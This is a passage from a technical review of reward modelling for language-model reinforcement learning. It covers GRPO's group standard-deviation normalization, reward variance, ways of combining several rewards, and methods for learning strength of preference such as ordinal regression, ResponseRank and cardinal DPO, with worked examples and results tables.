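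Dividing by a group's standard deviation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 1 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so the upper gap is still nine times the lower one. GOPO's evenly spaced signals would make the two gaps equal. In Stevens's terms, group normalization treats the scores for each prompt as an interval scale with its own zero and unit. Two responses have only one gap between them, so the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether people prefer the better one 52% or 98% of the time.

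Dividing scores by their group's standard deviation also changes the KL penalty's strength relative to the reward. GRPO applies the penalty separately, after normalizing the rewards, so the division has the same effect as multiplying beta by each prompt's standard deviation. With a beta of 0.1, the two groups in the example effectively get betas of 0.041 and 0.0041. If the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, the optimal policy has the same KL divergence on every prompt, as it does with quantile rewards.

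### When the division amplifies noise

A small spread in scores can mean that the responses are about equally good, in which case the gaps between scores may be mostly error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by treating each score as a true value plus random noise, so that the variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus that of the noise.

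Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt, while the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 2 on a medical prompt and 0.1 on a poem prompt. Noise then makes up 6% of the variance in the medical scores and 96% of the variance in the poem scores. Before dividing by each group's standard deviation, the medical advantages are about four times as large as the poem advantages. The division makes them the same size, so the poem's nearly random scores affect the language model as much as the medical scores do. It gives more weight to the prompts with the noisiest scores, although it doesn't make any single prompt's scores noisier.

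Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model. In some runs, they multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much a response differed in either wording or meaning from the others in its group. The last column gives the average number of answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Reward | Group division | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard v2 win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
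|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline is well within the margin of error. The change probably also altered the overall size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from the penalty's different relative strength rather than from better weighting of prompts.

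To keep the overall size comparable, Weng and colleagues replaced division by the standard deviation with multiplication by 6, which turns the example groups into −3, 0, 3 and −0.3, 0, 0.3. Their reward combined ratings from a language-model judge with checks by a program. In a diagnostic comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the two versions improved at a similar rate early in training. Later, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak, both on the training reward and on IFEval. This supports the noise explanation, but it is a single comparison, and it used a different judge from the paper's main experiments.

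### When the division helps

A small spread is more informative when a program marks each answer right or wrong. If seven of eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong and one is right, the correct answer is a real success on a hard problem, and a developer may want it to have a large effect on training.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the group's standard deviation depends only on the number of correct answers. If k of G answers are correct, it is:

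√(k × (G − k)) / G

Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to this standard deviation. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the update is proportional to its square. This table shows both for groups of eight, assuming that the correct and incorrect answers differ by the same amount in each group:

| Correct answers | Relative update with division | Relative update without division |
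|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the division, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets an update 66% as large as one it solves half the time, compared with 44% without the division. The division therefore shifts training towards very hard and very easy problems. With or without it, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. Using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would fall into this category. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

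Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 problems, each represented by a single adjustable success rate. The average success rate on the hardest quarter rose to 99% with the division and 88% without it. Removing the division made every update smaller, so some of this difference may come from slower learning overall. The simulation also didn't use a language model, so it left out how learning to solve one problem can help or hurt performance on others.

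In real training with rewards of 0 and 1, the choice may not matter much. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that the nonzero standard deviations for a group of eight range only from 0.33 to 0.50, a factor of 1.51. They trained language models to recommend films, books and music, rewarding each title that a real person had recommended for the same request. Across ten combinations of model and data set, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave better recommendations six times, and dividing by the batch's did so four times. The difference was usually about half a percentage point or less. Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that removing the division had little effect on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

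Fractional rewards don't have this protection. Suppose 40 people answer a request for films, and the reward for a title is the share of them who named it. In a group of eight lists, one scores 0.025 because it includes a film that only one person named, and the other seven score zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the first list an advantage of about 2.6. If all 40 people had named the film, the list's advantage would be the same.

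This amplification can make training unstable, but doesn't always. In one run with such fractional rewards, Li, Jiang and colleagues saw the KL divergence jump from 0.6 to 47. After they added controls on list length, a different model trained normally with fractional rewards, and group division gave better results than batch division.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

When scores aren't divided by the group's standard deviation, small score gaps produce small updates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this using reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the language model's own responses to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses.

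They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a language model writes two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second model's scores have 10,000 times the variance. The lower bound on training time is therefore about 22 times as large with the first model, and the actual difference in training time can be larger.

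If all of the first reward model's gaps were 100 times too small, the problem would be easy to fix by multiplying its scores by 100. This would multiply the variance by 10,000 without making the reward model any better at separating good responses from bad ones. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same scale before comparing their variances. A low variance is informative only after this step, when it means that a reward model barely distinguishes between the responses the language model is likely to write, even if it gives much higher or lower scores to responses the language model almost never writes.

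A perfectly accurate reward model can still be poor for training. For example, it might score gibberish at −1 and every sensible answer between 0.50 and 0.51, all in the right order. A language model that already avoids gibberish would learn very slowly from these scores because its responses would all score nearly the same. A less accurate reward model that scores one good answer far above everything else could train it faster. For the same reason, a reward model can work well with one language model and badly with another that writes different kinds of responses.

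Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They also made a version of these scores with the same order but smaller gaps, and trained other reward models on different mixtures of data. The table shows five of the rewards they used.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
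|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% |

The true reward increased much more slowly when the researchers trained on the version with smaller gaps than when they trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models, and sometimes fell.

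After one epoch, the increase in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy, measured on both the language model's own and other models' responses, predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance increased its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate and did not increase the true reward the most.

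Group division would remove much of the slowdown, because it gives every group with unequal scores the same spread. This helps if the small gaps are accurate, but it amplifies noise if they are mostly noise, as in the poem example. A second reward model trained on different data, as in Bai and colleagues' test, can help distinguish accurate gaps from noise.

### Adding rewards sets an exchange rate

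Developers often want a response to meet several criteria, and the simplest way to combine them is to add their scores. Adding the scores determines how much a gain on one criterion counts relative to a gain on another, whether or not the developer chose that weighting. If a response can gain 1 point for correctness or 1 point for format, the two improvements count equally toward the total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) used a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1 to train models to call external tools. If the two rewards are added, a response that scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format would total 3, and one that scores 1.5 and 1 would total 2.5. If the developer rescales correctness to run from 0 to 1, the totals become 1 and 1.75, and the second response ranks higher.

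Units therefore matter even for best-of-n selection once the score is a sum.

Before combining their rewards, Weng and colleagues divide their judge's overall rating, which runs from 0 to 10, by 10 and clip it to between 0 and 1, so that it has the same range as the other two scores. Scores with the same range can still have unequal influence on the combined reward. If the overall ratings in a group all fall between 0.7 and 0.8 while a program gives some responses 0 and others 1, the program's score largely determines how the responses rank.

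### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards, then normalizes the total. Suppose two responses to one prompt have total rewards of 0 and 1, and two responses to another prompt have total rewards of 0 and 2. The better response meets one extra criterion on the first prompt and two on the second, but it gets an advantage of 1 in both cases.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. The better response gets an advantage of 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is larger and gives 0.71 and 1.41. GDPO then normalizes these totals across the whole batch so that their overall size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

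Separate normalization also prevents a reward with a wide range from dominating. The next table compares the two methods on a made-up group of four responses. It leaves out GDPO's last step, which doesn't change the order of the responses.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Sum | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.34 |
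| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.53 | −2.34 |

Correctness largely determines the order of the responses under GRPO, but separate normalization gives format as much influence as correctness. Response C then gets a higher advantage than response A, even though A's tool call is perfect and C's is mostly wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the developer cares about format.

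Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the tool-calling task, averaging five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The model trained using GRPO without the division learned to make correct tool calls but never to follow the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference between the ranges of the correctness and format rewards may also have contributed. When four responses are about equally correct, their scores differ mainly in format. Group division enlarges that difference, but without division it remains small compared with the correctness gaps on other prompts. Because the format check is exact, these small gaps reflected real differences between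 responses rather than noise.

GDPO also did well when the rewards had equal ranges. Liu and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 29.4% of problems from the AIME competition, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often (6.5% against 10.8%). The gains were smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks.

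### Equal variance does not mean equal importance

Dividing two rewards by their standard deviations gives them the same variance, but it also makes their relative weight depend on the other responses in the group. In the group of four responses above, correct format is worth about 4.5 points of correctness. If correctness had a standard deviation of 0.2 in the group for another prompt, and half of those responses had the right format, correct format would be worth 0.4 points. The developer didn't choose either value, and correct format is no more useful on the first prompt than on the second.

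Rare failures have especially large effects. If one of 16 responses fails a check and the others pass, the failing response gets a normalized score of −3.9 for that check. This score is the same whether the check is for a missing heading or a dangerous drug dose.

Developers can multiply the normalized rewards by weights, but the weights may not work as intended. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the model exceeded the length limit about as rarely as before. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics, so the model satisfied it first even when its reward had less weight.

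Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. This rule directly prioritizes correctness over length, since a short wrong answer earns nothing. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Multiplying rewards also avoids the need to choose a common unit. Doubling the scale of one reward doubles every product, so the ranking of responses stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying quality by diversity gave a 55.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.2% for adding normalized versions of the two, with similar results on most of the other tests.

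Multiplying rewards requires a meaningful zero, which a Bradley-Terry score doesn't have. Suppose one response has a quality score of 2 and a diversity score of 1, and another has a quality score of 3 and a diversity score of 0.5. The products are 2 and 1.5. If we subtract 4 from both quality scores, the Bradley-Terry predictions stay the same, but the products become −2 and −0.5, which reverses the order. A developer who multiplies Bradley-Terry scores should first fix the zero for each prompt, for example with a reference response, and make sure the resulting scores are positive.

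When several judges measure the same thing, human labels can provide a common unit for their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) notes that converting each judge's scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them. If the scores don't have equal intervals, the developer first has to map them to a common target, for instance with isotonic regression on separate data. Helpfulness and safety have no such target until someone decides how much helpfulness is worth a given loss of safety.

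### Requiring every criterion to be met

Adding raw scores lets a strength on one criterion compensate for a weakness on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoid much of this by adding log-sigmoid rewards, which are the logarithms of the probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference response on each criterion. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities:

ln P(helpful) + ln P(harmless) = ln(P(helpful) × P(harmless))

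If people's judgements of the two criteria are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response meets both. In the paper's example, one response does well on both criteria and another does very well on only one:

| Response | Probability of meeting criterion A | Probability of meeting criterion B | Sum of raw scores | Probability of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
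| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Uneven | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw scores here measure each response's gap from the reference response in log-odds. The two responses have equal total scores, so KL-regularized training on raw scores would not favour either one. With log-sigmoid rewards and a beta of 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced response by 1.8.

The relative weight of the two criteria now depends on how well the response already does on each. For the uneven response, a small increase in the log-odds for criterion A raises the reward about 55 times as much as the same increase for criterion B, on which 99% of people already prefer the response to the reference.

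Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this by training a model to be both helpful and harmless. They counted a response as a win only if it beat the median response of the reference policy on both criteria, according to a separate reward model. The sum of log-sigmoid rewards gave a higher win rate than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every level of KL divergence. It also did better in best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples. Transforming a single reward this way can't change which response best-of-n selects, so the improvement there came from how the method combined the two rewards.

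The developer balances the criteria by choosing reference responses instead of weights. If the reference for helpfulness is weaker, most responses beat it easily, and training concentrates on harmlessness. But the references only set the level a response must reach on each criterion, not how bad it is to fall short.

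## Collecting and learning strength of preference

Choices alone don't show how much better people find one response than another. A developer who wants score gaps to measure this has to collect something else. Annotators can grade their preferences, rate each response by itself, or say how much they would pay for the better one. A developer can also infer preference strength from how often annotators agree or how quickly they choose. Each kind of data measures strength only under certain assumptions about people:

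| Data | What annotators provide | What has to be true for it to measure strength |
|---|---|---|
| Graded preferences | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better" | Every annotator uses each grade for the same difference, on every kind of prompt |
| Absolute ratings | A rating for each response by itself | Annotators keep to one standard, and the steps on the scale are equal |
| Annotator agreement | Several people's choices on the same pair | People agree more when the difference matters more |
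| Response time | The time they take to choose | Stronger preferences make people choose faster, and little else affects their speed |
| Willingness to pay | The most they would pay for the better response | A dollar is worth the same to everyone |

Wang and colleagues collected graded preferences for their data set. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw grades was moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. They also dropped the close calls, the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, partly because the three most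 similar of five grades would agree better than all five even if the grades were random.

The grades fit the absolute ratings well. In about 93% of the strong preferences, the two responses' helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points, and in 58% of the slight ones they differed by 1. But the annotators rated both responses before they graded the pair, so they may have matched the grade to their own ratings. Ratings also contain information about differences between prompts, which is why training on them helped with data selection in the Poolwise experiments.

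The case for using response times to measure strength of preference comes from psychology. In the drift-diffusion model, which *ResponseRank* reviews, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. A larger utility gap makes the evidence build up faster, so the person chooses sooner. Tiredness, caution and long texts also affect the time. In MultiPref, a data set with four annotations per pair, a typical annotator's response times correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with how much the annotators agreed. The recorded times also included time spent writing justifications, which probably hid much of the effect of preference strength.

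### Adding grades to the Bradley-Terry loss

The simplest way to use grades is to adjust the Bradley-Terry loss. Let the gap be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A margin loss subtracts m from the gap, while a weighted loss multiplies the whole loss by m:

margin loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

weighted loss = −m × ln σ(gap)

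For a "much better" pair with a gap of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13, the weighted loss is 0.38 and the margin loss is 1.31. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe soft labels, which replace the certain choice with a probability, such as 95% for "much better" and 75% for "slightly better". They object that none of these methods follows from a model of how people assign grades, so the developer has to pick the numbers by intuition.

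The choice of loss can change which response gets the higher score. Suppose a network treats 100 pairs as alike. In 70 of them the annotator finds A slightly better, and in the other 30 the annotator finds B much better. If nothing else limits the gap, these are the best fits:

| Loss | Fitted gap in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.85 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.31 |
| Soft labels of 75% and 95% | 0.16 |
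| Weights of 1 and 3 | −0.25 |
| Squared error, with grades of 1 and −3 as the target gaps | −0.20 |

If "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better", the average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B should score higher. The ordinary loss wrongly scores A higher, and the margin loss widens the gap. The 30 strong preferences for B already push against the gap with most of their maximum force, so a margin can add little to it, while the margin of 1 adds a lot to the force from the 70 slight preferences for A.

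The weighted loss gets the sign right because its fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's total weight to B's, here ln(70/90). But the size of the gap doesn't measure strength of preference. If all 100 annotators prefer A, no finite gap fits best, whether they find A slightly better or much better. The weights only affect how fast the gap grows during training.

A margin also makes a Bradley-Terry model less calibrated. If annotators slightly prefer A in 90 of 100 similar pairs and slightly prefer B in the other 10, the ordinary loss gives a score gap of 2.2, which correctly predicts that annotators will prefer A 90% of the time. Adding a margin of 1 to each comparison raises the gap to 3.1, which predicts 96%.

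Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same pairs. They started either from an ordinary language model or from a regression model they had already trained on helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | RewardBench score, from a language model | RewardBench score, from a regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
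| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss did best from both starting points, but the differences were small. The regression model scored 93.0 without any preference data, so the ratings alone provided most of the benefit of knowing preference strength.

### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, which learns from the data how large a gap each grade represents. Their model places thresholds along the range of possible gaps. With random variation between annotators, the probability that A gets at least a certain grade is:

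P(grade k or higher) = σ(gap − threshold k)

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for B. The model then predicts these grades:

| Grade | Probability at a gap of 0 | Probability at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 5% | 27% |
| A better | 14% | 35% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 20% |
| About equal | 24% | 11% |
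| B better by any amount | 38% | 8% |

Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades as likely as possible, so the developer doesn't have to decide that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better". The method assumes that all annotators share the same thresholds and amount of noise. If careful annotators grade programs and hurried ones grade poems, the score units will differ between programs and poems, just as they do with plain choices.

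Ordinal regression also doesn't estimate the average grade. In the example with 70 slight and 30 strong preferences, it gives a gap of 0.08 in favour of A if the thresholds stay at these values.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two data sets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. Averaged over the six combinations of model and data set, the accuracies were:

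| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weighted | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each side | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, penalty for each threshold on the wrong side | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression performed best overall, though it scored 2.1 points below the weighted loss in one combination on RewardBench. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

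They also tested how much the exact grades mattered by moving every training label up or down one level at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. This shows robustness to noise, as they say, but it also means that a reward model can do well on this benchmark without precise information about preference strength.

Predicting the grades themselves is a more direct test. On 448 new pairs, symmetric ordinal regression predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other three losses, and the best of these came within one level only 48.7% of the time.

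That comparison probably overstates the advantage. In the HelpSteer2 grades that Wang and colleagues describe, about 22% of pairs are ties and 33% are slight preferences. Always answering "about equal" would therefore be within one level about 55% of the time, more often than any of the other three models. Ordinal regression clearly learned something about strength, but the other models' thresholds seem to have worked very badly.

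### Fewer errors on a smaller scale

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the size of the mistakes made by two reward models, one trained with symmetric ordinal regression and the other an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Both were trained from Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2. Whenever a model scored the worse response higher, they recorded the gap between the two scores, which they call the error margin.

| | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Ordinal regression |
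|---|---|---|
| Errors on RewardBench | 433 | 282 |
| Average error margin | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest error margin, approximately | 20 | 2.5 |

The 35% drop in errors is a real improvement in ranking, because changing the scale of the scores can't change their order. The 87% drop in the average error margin is much harder to interpret, because multiplying all the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 0.13 would also bring its average error margin to 0.50, and it would still make the same 433 errors.

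The two scales probably differ. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if ordinal regression puts every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. They prevent this growth with a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also limits the scores. In their training runs with the penalty, the scores of preferred responses on new data settled between about 0 and 2, and those of rejected responses between about −1 and −2. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no thresholds to penalize, so its score gaps could keep growing.

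A fairer measure would divide the average error margin by the average gap on correctly ranked pairs. If that gap were 7.7 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the ordinal model, the average error would be half the size of the average correct gap for both, and ordinal regression's errors would be no less severe. The researchers analyzed only the incorrectly ranked pairs, so their results don't rule this out.

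The smaller scale can still be useful because, with the same beta, a wrong gap of 0.5 would do less damage in KL-regularized training than one of 3.83. But the smaller correct gaps would also have less effect, and a developer could get the same result from the ordinary model by raising beta.

### Ranking comparisons instead of responses

*ResponseRank* avoids converting strength into numbers at all. It assumes only that a signal, such as response time, can put some comparisons in order from strongest to weakest preference. The method has four steps:

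1. Divide the comparisons into strata, which are groups where the signal should mean the same thing. For response times, one stratum might contain all the comparisons by one annotator, so that a fast reader's choices don't all look like strong preferences.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that a correct score gap is positive.
3. Rank the comparisons within each stratum by strength, with the fastest choice at the top. Add an imaginary comparison at the bottom, called the anchor, whose gap is always zero.
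4. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely, using the Plackett-Luce model.

Suppose one annotator's three comparisons, from fastest to slowest, have predicted gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. The Plackett-Luce model fills the ranking from the top down, each time dividing e to the power of a comparison's gap by the sum for everything not yet ranked:

P(ranking) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18

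The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, since e⁰ is 1. The loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.70. If the predicted gaps were instead 0.5, 1 and 2, the weakest preference would have the largest gap and the loss would rise to 3.58. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, because it adds up a separate loss for each gap and only the order of the gaps has changed.

The model learns the direction of each preference from the anchor, since a negative gap would put a real comparison below it. When a stratum has only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(gap), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. A developer can therefore mix comparisons with and without a strength signal. But once the rankings influence the gaps, the gaps no longer estimate the log-odds of a choice, and their calibration needs a new test.

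### The Pearson Distance Correlation

Accuracy can't show whether a reward model has learned preference strength, and a calibration test mixes errors of order with errors of size. *ResponseRank* therefore introduces the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted utility gaps over random pairs, ignoring their signs:

PDC = correlation(|true gap|, |predicted gap|)

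A value of 1 means that predicted gaps rise in a straight line with true gaps, and 0 means that their sizes are unrelated. Here is a small example with three pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pairs in the right order | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 2 | 6 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 | −0.19 |
| Model 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

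The calculation for model 2 starts by subtracting each row's average from its entries. The true gaps become −2, −1 and 3, and the predicted gaps become 1, −1 and 0. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives −1. Dividing that by √(14 × 2), the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares, gives −0.19.

Model 3 gets a perfect PDC although it ranks every pair backwards, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Adding the same constant to the size of every gap also leaves PDC unchanged. Predicted gaps of 5, 6 and 10 would get a PDC of 1, although the largest is only twice the smallest, while the largest true gap is six times the smallest. KL-regularized training would treat those gaps very differently from the true ones, whatever the beta.

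### Simulated annotators

Calculating PDC requires true utilities, which researchers have only in simulations. *ResponseRank* created items with 20 random attributes and used a random neural network to assign their utilities. Simulated annotators made choices and produced response times, and each of five strata had its own typical speed. Each reward model trained on 50 comparisons, and the table shows averages over 100 runs.

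| Simulated choices | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data, or about 31 to 42 comparisons instead of 50. The ordinary model's PDC is well above zero, so a network learns something about strength of preference from plain choices when it can generalize between similar items.

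The gain depends on good strata. When the researchers put all the response times in one ranking, PDC fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, worse than ignoring the times. Shuffling the times at random lowered it to between 0.23 and 0.27. The simulation also made response times depend on utility gaps, the assumption most in doubt for real annotators.

### Real annotators

For its language-model experiments, *ResponseRank* used MultiPref and trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B. The true utilities are unknown here, so the results measure only whether the reward models rank responses correctly. The paper suggests calculating an approximate PDC by treating the scores of a Bradley-Terry model trained on a full data set as the true utilities. A reward model would then get a higher PDC for matching the Bradley-Terry model's score gaps, including any errors in them.

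| Source of the strength ranking | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own grade, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no better than a random order. The annotators' own grades gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance over the 30 runs. Only agreement clearly helped. The researchers calculated it by counting each clear preference as 1 and each slight one as 0.5, subtracting the votes for the other response, and dividing by four. Four slight preferences for the same response therefore give 0.5, as do two clear preferences and two ties.

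With agreement rankings, ResponseRank matched the ordinary model's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs needs four annotations, so the smaller set takes 2.8 times as many annotations as labeling the full set once. A developer could instead spend the same money on labeling more pairs once each.

How the method uses agreement does seem to matter. When the researchers gave the same agreement values to a Bradley-Terry model as soft labels, its score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The rankings were also sensitive to errors. When the researchers shuffled half of the strength values, ResponseRank did worse than the ordinary model.

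### From reward models to trained policies

A reward model that is more accurate on a benchmark won't necessarily train a better language model. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only reward models, and *ResponseRank* did the same in its language experiments. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train a language model that scored 85.0 on the chat benchmark Arena Hard, the highest score at the time. That score depended on everything they used, including the data, the regression model and the weighted loss, so it doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

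*ResponseRank* trained policies in three simulated robot tasks and a simulated highway merge, using true differences in reward as the strength signal. Without added noise, its method earned a higher average final reward than Bradley-Terry in three of the four tasks. In the swimming task, the average was 168 compared with 21, but results varied so much over five runs that even this difference is uncertain. In the fourth, a walking task, ResponseRank did slightly worse, at 2,364 compared with 2,532.

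### The argument for cardinal feedback

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers that show how much better one response is than another. Its proof that order isn't enough uses two language models that differ on only two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers could agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any training method that uses only those data would select the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they consider worse.

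The proof assumes that every label correctly identifies the better response. If people choose with random errors, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, how often they choose each response can give some information about the strength of their preference. The impossibility result is therefore strongest for the usual data set, which has one judgement per pair. Repeated judgements would help, but the score gap would still be larger for an obvious typo than for a subtle medical error.

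Training does make such trade-offs. In a DPO run, the researchers followed 100 validation examples, and the loss rose on 27% of them while the average loss fell. DPO uses no information about which of those increases were worth accepting.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also proves exactly how much scale information is needed to choose the best language model. Two reward functions rank all language models identically if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus any offset for each prompt. The multiplier has to be the same for every prompt, so rewards need a common unit across prompts. They don't need a common zero, because each prompt's offset adds the same amount to every model's total.

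### Paying for a better response

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proposes money as the common unit. The researchers hired five labelers, who compared more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. For some of the data, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Stating a value took the labelers roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

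In one example with a high value (6.34), a user asked about common data structures and the rejected response was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the nuclear family adequately.

The training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), uses the stated value w as a target for the language model's log-odds:

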